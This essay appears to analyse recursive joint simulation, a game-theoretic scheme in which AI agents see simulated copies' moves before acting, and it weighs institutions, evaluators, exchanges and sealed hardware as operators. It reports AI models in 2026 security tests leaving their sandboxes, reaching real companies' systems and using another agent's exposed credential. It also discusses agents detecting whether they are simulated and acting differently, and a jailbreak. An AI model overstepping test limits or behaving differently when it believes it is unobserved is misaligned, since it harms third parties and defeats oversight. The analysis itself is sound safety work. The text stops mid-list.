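# Trusted third parties for joint simulation between AI agents: who could run it and under what conditions

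## How joint simulation works and what its operator must guarantee

Joint simulation is a proposed way for AI agents with conflicting interests to cooperate. An agent is an AI system that acts for a principal, who may be a person, a firm or a state. Unlike with a human negotiator, anyone who holds an agent's program can copy it, place the copy in a situation of their choosing and watch what it does. In a joint simulation, an operator runs copies of all the agents in the situation they are about to face, and all the agents see the result before they act for real. The operator may be an institution, a machine or a protocol. If it is separate from the principals, and they all rely on its honesty and competence, it is a trusted third party.

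The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) formalizes it and proves that it can make cooperation stable even between agents that pursue only their own principals' gain. The proof depends on a few assumptions about what the agents see and do not see, and the operator has to make nearly all of them true.

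### One simulation changes nothing

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). So two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer 2. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

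Current language models seem to follow this logic closely. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas of this kind, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly these payoffs, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. The recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

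Suppose the two agents can watch one simulation. The operator copies both of them, has the copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and shows the moves on a screen in front of the originals. Say both copies cooperated. Each original knows that the other's copy cooperated, but it also knows that it is real, because the copies had no screen. Nothing it does now can influence what the other agent sees. Defecting still raises its payoff by 1, so it defects, and the other agent does the same for the same reason. The copies' cooperation is no evidence of how the originals will act, since an agent can follow the policy of cooperating when there is no screen and defecting when there is one. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome.

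### Simulations inside simulations

Recursive joint simulation fixes this problem by giving the copies a screen as well, and the copies of those copies, and so on. An endless nest of simulations would never produce an answer, so a random draw at each level determines whether to add another. Kovarik and colleagues give short pseudocode for the procedure, which amounts to the following steps.

1. Before asking the real agents for a move, the operator makes a random draw. With probability p, the simulation probability, it first runs the whole procedure again one level down. With probability 1 − p it does not.
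2. The level below begins with a draw of its own, so the nest deepens until some draw comes up "stop".
3. At the deepest level the copies see an empty record. They choose their moves, and the operator writes the moves down.
4. The copies one level up see that record and choose, and the operator adds their moves to it. The record grows in this way as it passes upwards.
5. The real agents see the complete record and choose. Their moves alone determine the payoffs.

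If the draws in an encounter come up "go on", "go on", "stop", the game is played three times. The bottom pair sees nothing and, say, cooperates. The middle pair sees one round of mutual cooperation and cooperates too. The real pair sees two rounds of mutual cooperation and makes the moves that matter. In the code, each agent is a function that turns a record into a move, and the same function runs at all three levels. An agent can tell from the record how many simulations lie below it, but not how many levels lie above.

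So an agent that sees two simulations may be real, or it may be a copy one, five or fifty levels below reality. However many simulations it has seen, the probability that it is n levels below reality is pⁿ(1 − p), so the probability that it is real (n = 0) is 1 − p. In Kovarik and colleagues' example, the chance of stopping is 1% (p = 0.99), so any agent asked to move has a 1% chance of being the one whose move counts.

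An agent that sees exactly two simulations can use ordinary conditioning to assign a probability to "I am the real one", because at most one pair in any encounter acts after seeing exactly two. This avoids most of the philosophical dispute over such probabilities, which comes mainly from puzzles in which someone wakes several times and cannot tell the wakings apart. Two of the three general methods that Kovarik and colleagues consider give the figure of 1 − p. The third, which they call generalised single halfing, gives strange answers even for ordinary repeated games. If a fair coin decides whether a game has one round or two, a player using this method in round one would put the chance of a second round at 1/3.

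Joint simulation also depends on an assumption about the agents, that their copies care about what happens in reality. A copy that cared instead about the points in its own simulated game would be playing a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and would defect. Kovarik and colleagues consider the assumption natural because a designer who wants real-world results will instruct the agent to pursue them.

### When cooperation pays

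Suppose both agents adopt a policy that game theorists call grim trigger. An agent following it cooperates if the record is empty or shows only cooperation, and defects if the record shows any defection. Would either agent gain by departing from this policy?

Consider an agent that sees a clean record and thinks about defecting. With probability 1 − p it is real, and it collects 3. With probability p it is a copy. The pair above it then sees the defection, that pair and every later pair defects, and the real agents end with 1 each. The agent expects

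(1 − p) × 3 + p × 1 = 3 − 2p

from defecting, against 2 from cooperating. Cooperation holds when 3 − 2p is no more than 2, that is, when p is at least 1/2. In words, the agent must think it at least as likely as not that it is a copy.

The threshold depends on the payoffs: p must be at least the extra gain from betraying a cooperator (here 3 − 2) divided by the difference between the payoffs for betraying a cooperator and for mutual defection (here 3 − 1). If betraying a cooperator yielded 11 instead of 3, the threshold would be 9/10. A larger gain from betrayal therefore requires a higher simulation probability, which takes more computing time.

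A copy's defection matters because the other side sees it. This argument does not require one agent's choice to be evidence about a similar agent's choice, an idea that decision theorists disagree about.

### The equivalence with a repeated game

The reasoning resembles that in repeated games, where the same players meet many times and can punish defection in later rounds. Kovarik and colleagues prove that recursive joint simulation of any game with simulation probability p gives every combination of strategies the same expected payoffs as an indefinitely repeated version of that game, in which each round is followed by another with probability p.

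The first of the two steps in their proof treats the nested simulations as a repeated game of unknown length in which only the final round determines the payoffs. The deepest copies move first, so they play round one, and the real agents move last, so they play the final round. Any given record of moves has the same probability in the nested simulations as in the repeated game.

The second step is to show that counting only the final round's payoff is equivalent, in expectation, to counting a small fraction of every round's payoff. If rounds are numbered from 0, round t is the last with probability pᵗ(1 − p), so its payoff carries that weight when only the last round counts. In an ordinary repeated game, round t takes place with probability pᵗ. If the players receive a fraction 1 − p of each round's payoff, round t again carries the weight pᵗ(1 − p). Because the weights are the same for every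 t, a strategy does equally well in both games.

Only the average payoffs match those of a repeated game, though. In a repeated game, luck averages out over many rounds, while here a single real play determines the whole payoff. This makes no difference for two agents that always cooperate, but it makes a large difference for agents whose policy varies with the length of the record.

Because of this equivalence, results about repeated games also apply to recursive joint simulation. The most important is the folk theorem, which holds for any number of players. If p is close enough to 1, any combination of expected payoffs that the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome, provided every player gets more than the others could hold it down to (in the Prisoner's Dilemma, more than 1 each). Joint simulation therefore makes mutual cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since lopsided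 arrangements can be equilibria too. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, because an agent can do no better than defect when the others are certain to defect.

Tewolde and colleagues provide some evidence on how real systems play the repeated game. They had models meet repeatedly, with a 0.8 probability of another round after each one, and showed them the last three rounds. Averaged over the four dilemmas, the models recovered about 59% of the gap between everyone defecting and everyone cooperating, compared with 7% in single encounters. The figure rose to 99% when better-scoring models could displace weaker ones in a simulated population. I would not apply these numbers directly to joint simulation.

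The models in the experiment earned points in every round, whereas a model in a joint simulation would have to work out that its current move probably earns nothing and matters only by affecting what a later copy sees. Tewolde and colleagues did not test whether models can do this, and the models they used are now at least a generation behind the strongest ones.

### What the simulation probability costs

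A high p protects cooperation against larger temptations, and the operator pays for it in runs. The average number of plays per encounter, the real one included, is 1/(1 − p). The number varies a good deal from one encounter to the next, because any single nest can go much deeper than the average. For the payoffs used here:

| Simulation probability p | Expected payoff from defecting (cooperating gives 2) | Average number of plays | Simulations exceeded in about 1 encounter in 1,000 |
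|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 10 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 100 | 687 |

More hardware does not shorten the wait much, because each pair needs the finished record from the level below before it moves. The levels therefore run one after another, and the delay grows with the number of runs. If a single play takes a minute, an encounter at p = 0.99 lasts an hour and forty minutes on average, and about one in a thousand lasts more than eleven hours. The added delay is trivial for two programs that each output a number, but it probably rules out anything but a low p for two agents that negotiate a contract over an afternoon.

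The record also gets longer as p rises. At p = 0.99, the successive copies of one agent together read an average of 9,900 past plays per encounter, compared with 2 at p = 0.5. Language model providers charge for every word a model reads, so reading the record could cost more than the plays themselves.

The minimum average number of plays needed for cooperation equals the gain from a successful betrayal divided by the gain from mutual cooperation, both measured from the payoff for mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that is 2 divided by 1, or two plays. If betrayal were worth a hundred times as much as cooperation, the minimum would be a hundred plays. Joint simulation therefore needs far more plays when one betrayal could win everything than when the temptation is modest.

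A single operator needs less computation than agents that simulate each other privately. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run one another's code before choosing a move, and describes one version as a decentralised implementation of the joint-simulation device. Such programs duplicate each other's work at every level of simulation. When the probability of simulating is high, their expected running time is infinite, even though they are certain to stop eventually. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected time finite. An operator that keeps one common record gets this saving automatically.

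### Why a known limit on depth undoes cooperation

The obvious economy is to cap the number of simulations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a publicly known cap destroys the whole effect.

Suppose p is 0.8 and everyone knows that the operator never runs more than four simulations. The real agents then see no simulation with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.16, two with 0.128, three with 0.1024 and four with 0.4096. An agent that sees four knows that it is real, because no copy ever sees that many, so it defects. An agent that sees three is either real or a copy whose record goes to agents that will defect whatever they read. Cooperating gains it nothing in either case, so it defects too. The same reasoning then applies to agents that see two, one or none, so no agent cooperates.

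A higher cap does not help, at least between perfectly rational agents, because the argument only needs a last step that everyone can identify. Simulating with certainty up to the cap does not help either, because the real agents would then always see the maximum, know that they were real and defect, exactly as with a single simulation. (Kovarik and colleagues at first equated this case with an ordinary game of fixed length, but later corrected this because only the last play counts.) In some other games, cooperation can survive a known limit. These are mostly games with more than one equilibrium, where the players can threaten each other with the worse one until the end.

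This is a practical problem because every real computer has a limit. One response is to keep the limit uncertain, so that an agent never sees a number of simulations that makes it more likely than not to be real. A finite machine can't guarantee this in every case, but it can make the exceptions extremely rare.

Another response is to hide the count. Suppose p is 0.8 with the same cap of four, but each pair sees only the most recent play. An agent that defects whenever it sees mutual cooperation gets 2 if there are no simulations, 3 if there is exactly one, and 1 otherwise. That averages 1.52, less than the 2 it gets by cooperating. Cooperation survives the cap because agents can't count the plays to tell when they have reached it. However, an agent may now see the same screen at several levels, which brings back the philosophical disputes about belief that the full record avoids. The equivalence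 theorem assumes the full record, so it does not cover this variant.

### Cecile and the two donors

Kovarik and colleagues give one example that they are confident would work today. Alice and Bob are each considering a donation to the same charity. Each would give a substantial sum if the other did too, but worries that the other will free-ride. Both authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each sends her a program that takes the sequence of donations from the nested simulations as input and outputs a number between 0 and 100,000. Cecile runs the recursive procedure on the two programs and donates the amounts that the top-level programs output.

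Alice's program might give $50,000 as long as both sides gave $50,000 in every earlier pair of donations, and nothing otherwise. If Bob's program does the same, and p is high enough given what the two of them care about, neither gains by submitting a program that gives less. If Bob's program gave nothing, it would do so in the simulations too, and Alice's program would then give nothing.

The example works because a program receives only a list of numbers, which looks the same in a simulation as in reality. This assumes, as Kovarik and colleagues note, that Cecile's implementation has no flaws, such as a security hole through which a program could pick up extra information. Another advantage, which they do not dwell on, is that Cecile makes the payment that the top-level program's output specifies, so Alice cannot submit one program and then donate by another.

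They also describe a harder case, in which the agents have to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts. The agents would then have access to everything in those accounts, and Cecile would need to build replicas of the banking systems that the agents could not tell from the originals. Experiments are needed to show whether this is feasible for capable agents.

### The operator's duties

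Whoever takes Cecile's place must make sure the theorem's assumptions hold. The operator must obtain true copies of the agents, run them faithfully, hide the depth and the random draw, give every level the same inputs, show all parties the same result, and keep the code secret.

The first guarantee is that the copies are true, because the same policy has to operate at every level, including the real one. A firm could submit a program that always cooperates, show the other side its spotless record, and then send a different program to the real encounter, collecting 3 while the other side gets 0. A small change might be enough, such as one extra instruction given to the agent after the operator has copied it.

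Running the copies faithfully means that each move in the record is the one the agent actually chose given the record so far. An operator colluding with one side could forge a history of cooperation and so lead the other side to cooperate with a defector. An operator could also use a lower p than it announced, to save computation. If it announces a p of 0.9 but uses 0.3, an agent that finds out expects 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.4 from defecting, and cooperation breaks down. The proof also treats the choices at successive levels as independent draws, as they would be in separate rounds, so an agent that randomises needs fresh random numbers at each level.

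The operator must hide the depth for the same reason as in the single-simulation case, since an agent that knows how many levels lie above it knows whether it is real. The operator must also draw the depth honestly. Suppose two agents settle on taking turns, so that one gives way when the record has an even number of plays and the other when it has an odd number. The depth then decides who gives way in reality, so an operator that could choose the depth could choose which agent wins.

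All the programs should also use the same random draw. Cooper and colleagues show that programs which simulate each other can reach the full range of folk-theorem outcomes if they share a source of randomness, but not otherwise. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. When the pirates' random draws are independent, one of them can defect three-quarters of the time. The others can detect this but cannot match their responses to the individual defections, so they hire lawyers on the wrong occasions and the defector averages at least 10.65 pieces instead of 10. With a common draw, equal shares of 10 are stable.

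The operator must keep everything an agent could perceive the same at every level, including the wording of its task, the tools it can call, the clock and the replies of outside systems. A high p, the probability that the agent is in a simulation, allows some imperfection. Suppose an agent notices a clue that is more common in reality than in simulation. With the payoffs used here, defecting is the better choice once the agent thinks it is more likely to be real than simulated. At p = 0.5 the slightest clue is enough. At p = 0.9 the clue has to be more than nine times as common in reality, and at p = 0.99 more than ninety-nine times. An operator with imperfect simulations can therefore compensate by running more of them, but this fails at any p if a clue never occurs in simulation, because an agent that notices it can tell it is real.

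All parties must see the same result because each agent responds to the record and expects the others to respond to the same one. If one agent sees a defection and the other sees none, the first punishes the second, which cannot tell why. With three or more agents, the record must also be complete. Cooper and colleagues construct a game in which one player can punish either of two others. If that player simulates only one of them, chosen at random, and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether the simulated player defected first or was punishing the one who did. A common record of everyone's moves, in order, shows which it was.

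The players see only each other's simulated moves, so secrecy of the code is more a consequence of the game's rules than a premise of the theorem. An agent's code or instructions may also contain its principal's bargaining limits, passwords or plans, which the other side does not need to predict cooperation. If one side obtained the other's program, it could run its own private simulations, and the game would become one-sided, with different properties. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, find that one-sided simulation no longer reliably benefits both players once the simulated player can randomise unpredictably, and that in some settings cooperation depends on a degree of privacy.

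These duties conflict in one respect, because the operator must hide the draw and the depth from the agents, which prevents them from checking its work during the simulation. Their principals could inspect the logs afterwards, when the real moves are made, but by then a cheated party has already lost. Some assurance must therefore exist beforehand, and it cannot depend on observing the simulation.

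Kovarik and colleagues posted their paper in February 2024 and have since revised it. In both versions, the first question they leave open is under what conditions recursive joint simulation could be achieved in practice. They suggest it might be done with an architecture built around a trusted third party, or with cryptographic tools that would let the players run the simulation among themselves.

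## The case for a neutral institution as operator

Both principals must trust the operator before the encounter begins, because their agents cannot check its work while the simulation runs. One long-established way to earn that trust is to be an organisation that people can sue. Cecile, in the donation example, is one person with a computer. A company, charity, public agency or exchange could take her place, provided it is separate from the principals and has its own legal identity.

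### What a legal identity adds

The principals' contract with the institution would set out its duties, such as making true copies and keeping the code secret. If the institution forged a record or ran fewer simulations than it had announced, the injured principal could claim damages. Auditors could inspect its logs, and customers could replace it. These remedies apply only after a breach, but the institution and everyone else involved would know about them in advance.

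The threat of damages and lost business deters cheating only if the institution expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose one principal offers $1 million for a forged record, and half of such forgeries are discovered. The institution must then stand to lose more than $2 million if it is caught. A small organisation may not own that much, and a court can't collect more than it has. The operator's assets and insurance therefore limit how valuable an encounter it can credibly run, although the risk of prison for its staff raises the limit somewhat.

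An operator's cheating is easier to detect here than in a human negotiation because the agents are programs. An auditor can give the stored copies the same record and the same random numbers, and check that they make the same moves. The principals can also detect a false simulation probability (p) without access to the operator's machines, by counting the simulations in each finished record. About one encounter in ten has no simulations if p is really 0.9, but about seven in ten have none if the operator secretly uses 0.3. Over ten encounters, the dishonest operator would produce five or more records without simulations about 95% of the time, and an honest one less than 0.2% of the time. This check requires several encounters, so a principal who uses the operator only once, for a large deal, has to rely on the operator's history with other customers.

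Human staff can also deal with events that the contract doesn't cover. If a copy crashes halfway through a simulation, or an outside service changes its replies between levels, they can stop the run, consult both sides and start again. But an operator that can void runs could also void those that a favoured side is about to lose, so the contract would have to specify who decides and who may appeal.

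Finally, an institution needs no new technology. Evaluation firms already run AI models through thousands of simulated situations under contract to several competing developers, though they have much less experience with agents that interact. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, says that moving from single models to groups of agents adds many sources of variation to the results, and she calls the outcome "a mess".

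### Government institutes

Two governments already have institutes that test advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British science ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both are publicly funded, so neither needs fees from the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI describes working with CAISI on the security of AI agents, and with AISI on safeguards against biological misuse.

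The institutes do not always get the access an operator would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method that gets round all the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but AISI could not run the tests that would have verified the final version.

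An institute acting as operator would need the authority to delay the encounter until it had the final version of each agent. A safety tester can publish its findings on an earlier version and note the difference, but using an earlier version defeats the purpose of a joint simulation, because the record is evidence only about the version that the operator copied.

### Evaluators outside and inside the companies

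METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and behaviour of advanced AI models, has come closest to acting as a joint operator. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, though they could approve which confidential evidence it included.

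Four competitors trusted METR, a small organisation, with their secrets in the same few weeks, which is good evidence that rivals can agree on a third party. But METR studied each company's models separately, so it did not have to run them against each other or show one company how another's model behaved.

Using a model is also different from holding a copy of it. Outside testers commonly reach a model through an API, which connects them to the developer's servers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers of its unreleased models to make the API the only connection out of the test environment by default. In a joint simulation, a developer that answered every call could count the calls and work out which one was real. It could also answer the real call with a different model. If both principals rented their agents from the same developer, that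 developer would see both sides. Either the operator must run the models on machines that the developers do not control, or the principals must trust the developers too.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company but are employed by an outside organisation, get deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to admit them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October, with internal tools much like those of the company's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged exchanges or, in general, the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's analysis and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly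 if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and saved versions of a model (checkpoints). Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

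Embedded evaluators would be awkward operators because a joint operator has to bring rivals' agents together, while the evaluators' access depends on keeping each company's secrets from the others. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, and the measures under discussion include barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another. METR's team at Anthropic already keeps its work from METR colleagues outside the team.

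Embedded staff could still play a supporting role by certifying that the copy a company hands over is the agent it actually uses. METR as an organisation still works with several companies. In October 2026 it published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and, two days later, the results of a three-week attempt to find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### Auditors and exchanges

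The 2026 audit laws in Illinois and California may increase the number of candidates, because steady demand for audits can support firms with professional standards, liability insurance and staff used to keeping clients' secrets. Auditing one company at a time does not give a firm the right to run two companies' agents together, so the principals would still have to grant that right by contract. Audit work might also create a conflict of interest, since a firm that had audited one side's agent would find it hard to report later that the agent had misbehaved.

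Market operators already provide simulations for competitors. In the European Union, the MiFID II directive and the detailed rules made under it require trading venues to give their members an environment in which to test trading algorithms. A venue can provide a simulation that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or offer dummy securities for members to trade. The test environment must be separate from the live market, and members must certify that they have tested their algorithms before using them.

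The precedent shows that a legislator can make realistic simulation a condition of running a market, but it differs from joint simulation in three ways. A member keeps its algorithm and connects it to the venue, so the venue never receives a copy. The tests are meant to find faults in the member's own algorithm, and do not give the member a record of how its competitors' algorithms will behave. Because the test system is separate, the member also knows when it is testing, and could program its algorithm to behave differently in tests.

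Unlike evaluators, an exchange can carry out the trades itself, as Cecile carries out the donations. If two trading firms gave it their algorithms, it could run the nested simulations and then execute the final orders. For agents that do something simple and well defined, such as placing an order or making a payment, an exchange or a bank is probably a better operator than any AI evaluator.

### Two rivals without a third party

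In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models directly, and they published the results that August. Each gave the other API access to models already on sale, with some safeguards switched off, and each ran its own tests. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed their developers' instructions well when users tried to override them. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

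The exercise shows that, without an intermediary, rivals will let each other examine their models and will accept some unflattering findings in public. But it required little of them, because the models were already available to any customer and never faced each other with something at stake. Each side also had to take the other's word for how it had run the tests. In a bargaining encounter, this arrangement would produce two private, one-sided simulations, and neither agent would see the common record on which cooperation depends.

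### One fault, four developers

Outside testing in 2026 showed what can go wrong when one organisation runs several rivals' models. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks, asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google to break into a fictional company's systems. The test environment should have been cut off from the internet but was not, and some of the models reached real organisations' systems.

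Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second error. The name Irregular had invented for the target company was also the domain name of a real website, and Irregular had not found this in its background check.

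In a separate test, AISI gave models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It did not tell them what they were allowed to do online. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI then identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of which involved an OpenAI model.

| Developer | Who ran the test | Internet access | Who found out, and when | When the public learned |
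|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic, on July 23–24, by reviewing its own transcripts | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told Meta in late July | Early August |
| Google | Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told Google at the end of July | Mid-September |
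| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AISI | Open on purpose | AISI, on July 28, after its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers | August 4 |

Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular informed all four developers, but Anthropic says it found its own cases and informed Irregular on July 27. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also connects Irregular with the July break-in at the software company Hugging Face, but OpenAI describes that break-in as a separate incident.

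AISI noticed its problem three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. The problem in Irregular's tests lasted for months. The Google cases date from May, and Anthropic later found a case from January that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found it only while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR.

Irregular says such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot in logs made up largely of simulated attacks. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing.

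Both companies then changed their procedures. Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also plans to agree on each test's set-up with customers in writing and recheck invented names before every run. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules that require testers to verify the isolation before each evaluation, monitor the model continuously and end any run that leaves the permitted area. Google also worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

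### Holding several rivals' agents at once

A joint simulation assumes that only the real agents' moves have consequences. In Irregular's tests, models that were supposed to be in a simulation affected real organisations. The risk is small in each run but grows with the number of runs. At a simulation probability of 0.99, an encounter includes 99 simulations on average, so an operator that failed once in 10,000 simulations would have a failure in about 1% of its encounters. Agents that negotiate prices would probably cause such failures less often than models instructed to break into computers. But an agent that has to use live websites needs a connection to them or a convincing replica, and Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test.

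An operator also cannot rely on the agents' good behaviour to make up for weak isolation. Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to model faults. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet.

Some of the new precautions suit joint simulation better than others. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to avoid claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). An operator can give the same instruction at every level, including the real one, without saying anything false. Anthropic also wants prompts to state what is in and out of scope for the exercise. This requires more care, because if any wording appears only in simulations, the real agent could infer from its absence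 that it is real.

A shared operator's mistakes can also affect all the developers that use it. One badly chosen name and one open connection affected four competing developers, each of which might have assumed its tests were private. In AISI's test, an OpenAI model found and used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. In a joint simulation, a trace like this could pass information between agents outside the common record, or reveal to one of them which level it was on. The operator would have to wipe the environment after every play and prevent any contact between agents beyond the moves they are supposed to exchange.

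Confidentiality also causes a problem after something goes wrong. On August 7 a journalist asked Irregular whether any clients were affected besides the three already known. The company would not go into details, Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular had informed Google about a week earlier. Google saw no need for public disclosure because the companies concerned had suffered no damage and knew what had happened. Irregular later explained that it had waited for all its customers to make their own statements.

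That may be a reasonable way to treat customers who have nothing to do with each other. But the principals in a joint simulation rely on the same record, so an operator that learns of a fault has to tell all of them at once, even if one of them would prefer that it stay silent. The contract should set out this duty in advance, along with who may see the logs.

### Who pays the operator

An operator that depends on one principal's money has a reason to favour that principal. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs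 they assess. The objection would be stronger for a joint operator, which could help a valued client in ways that directly harm the other side.

Even if the principals split the fee equally, a company that expects a hundred encounters a year would matter more to the operator than one that expects a single encounter. The fee should not depend on the result, because an operator that earned more when the agents cooperated would have a reason to forge cooperative records.

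Donations or public money would avoid both problems if there were enough of either. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argues that evaluators still lack a viable business model. The parties to a joint simulation might willingly pay for it because they benefit from it themselves, whereas safety evaluation mostly benefits the public.

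A company can also influence an operator by controlling what the operator may say. Reuters has seen a contract under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a joint operator could not do its job if one principal's employees were afraid to tell it that the submitted copy was out of date.

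### Who can compel it to disclose

If people can sue an institution, a court can also order it to hand over documents. The operator would hold copies of both agents, their instructions and perhaps their principals' bargaining limits. A competitor could try to obtain these in a lawsuit, and a regulator or an intelligence service could demand them. Deleting everything after the encounter would remove the danger, but the auditor would then have nothing to rerun and an injured principal would have no evidence. The principals have to weigh secrecy against accountability when they choose how long the operator keeps the material. Sealed hardware, which evaluators have tried in pilots, might reduce what the operator's staff can see.

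Two firms in the same country may accept an operator under that country's law, since they already entrust secrets to banks, lawyers and auditors under the same courts. But neither the United States nor China could safely give its agent to an operator under the other's law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order providers within US jurisdiction to produce data that they store abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the country's intelligence work. CAISI and METR are both American, so neither could run an encounter between the two governments' AI agents. AISI is under British law, but Britain is a close ally of the United States, so China would probably not regard it as neutral.

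Basing the operator in a neutral country would not necessarily make it trustworthy. Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments during and after the Cold War, and those governments trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company, and they read many of its customers' messages.

Rival states have had more success with institutions they staff jointly. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has sat in The Hague since 1981. Each country appoints three of its nine members, and the remaining three come from other countries. The two countries accepted its decisions on billions of dollars of claims while they had no diplomatic relations. A joint operator could copy this structure, with technical staff from both sides watching each other handle the machines. However, the tribunal settles disputes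 about the past and relies on evidence the parties choose to submit. An operator would need each state's working agent, and staff from the other state would be in the room where it runs.

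## The case for sealed hardware as operator

Sealed hardware could remove the need to trust most of those people. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. If the protection works, the machine's owner can't read the code and data inside or alter what the code does, though the owner can still switch the machine off. Principals who run their joint simulation in an enclave no longer need to trust an operator's staff, but they do have to trust the chip's maker, the program they agreed on, and anyone who can physically reach the machine.

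The main sealed-hardware products are Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, and the confidential computing mode of Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that run large AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines of this kind.

### What attestation establishes

A principal at the other end of a network connection can't see whether a machine really has an enclave, or which program runs in it. Remote attestation answers both questions with a signed statement from the hardware. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give its standard form:

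attestation = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the program that changes if even one character of the program does. The nonce is a random number that the principal has just chosen, so nobody can reply with an old statement. The signing key stays inside the hardware. The principal checks the signature with a public key that the chip's maker vouches for, then compares the hash with one computed from its own copy of the program.

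Attestation shows that a particular program is running on genuine hardware, but not that the program works as intended. The attestation is still valid if a bug lets an agent see which level it is on. The principals therefore have to study the code beforehand as closely as they would study a contract.

### A session from start to finish

1. The principals agree on a program. It contains the recursive procedure, the simulation probability, the agents' simulated surroundings, the permitted moves and a rule for what may leave the enclave.
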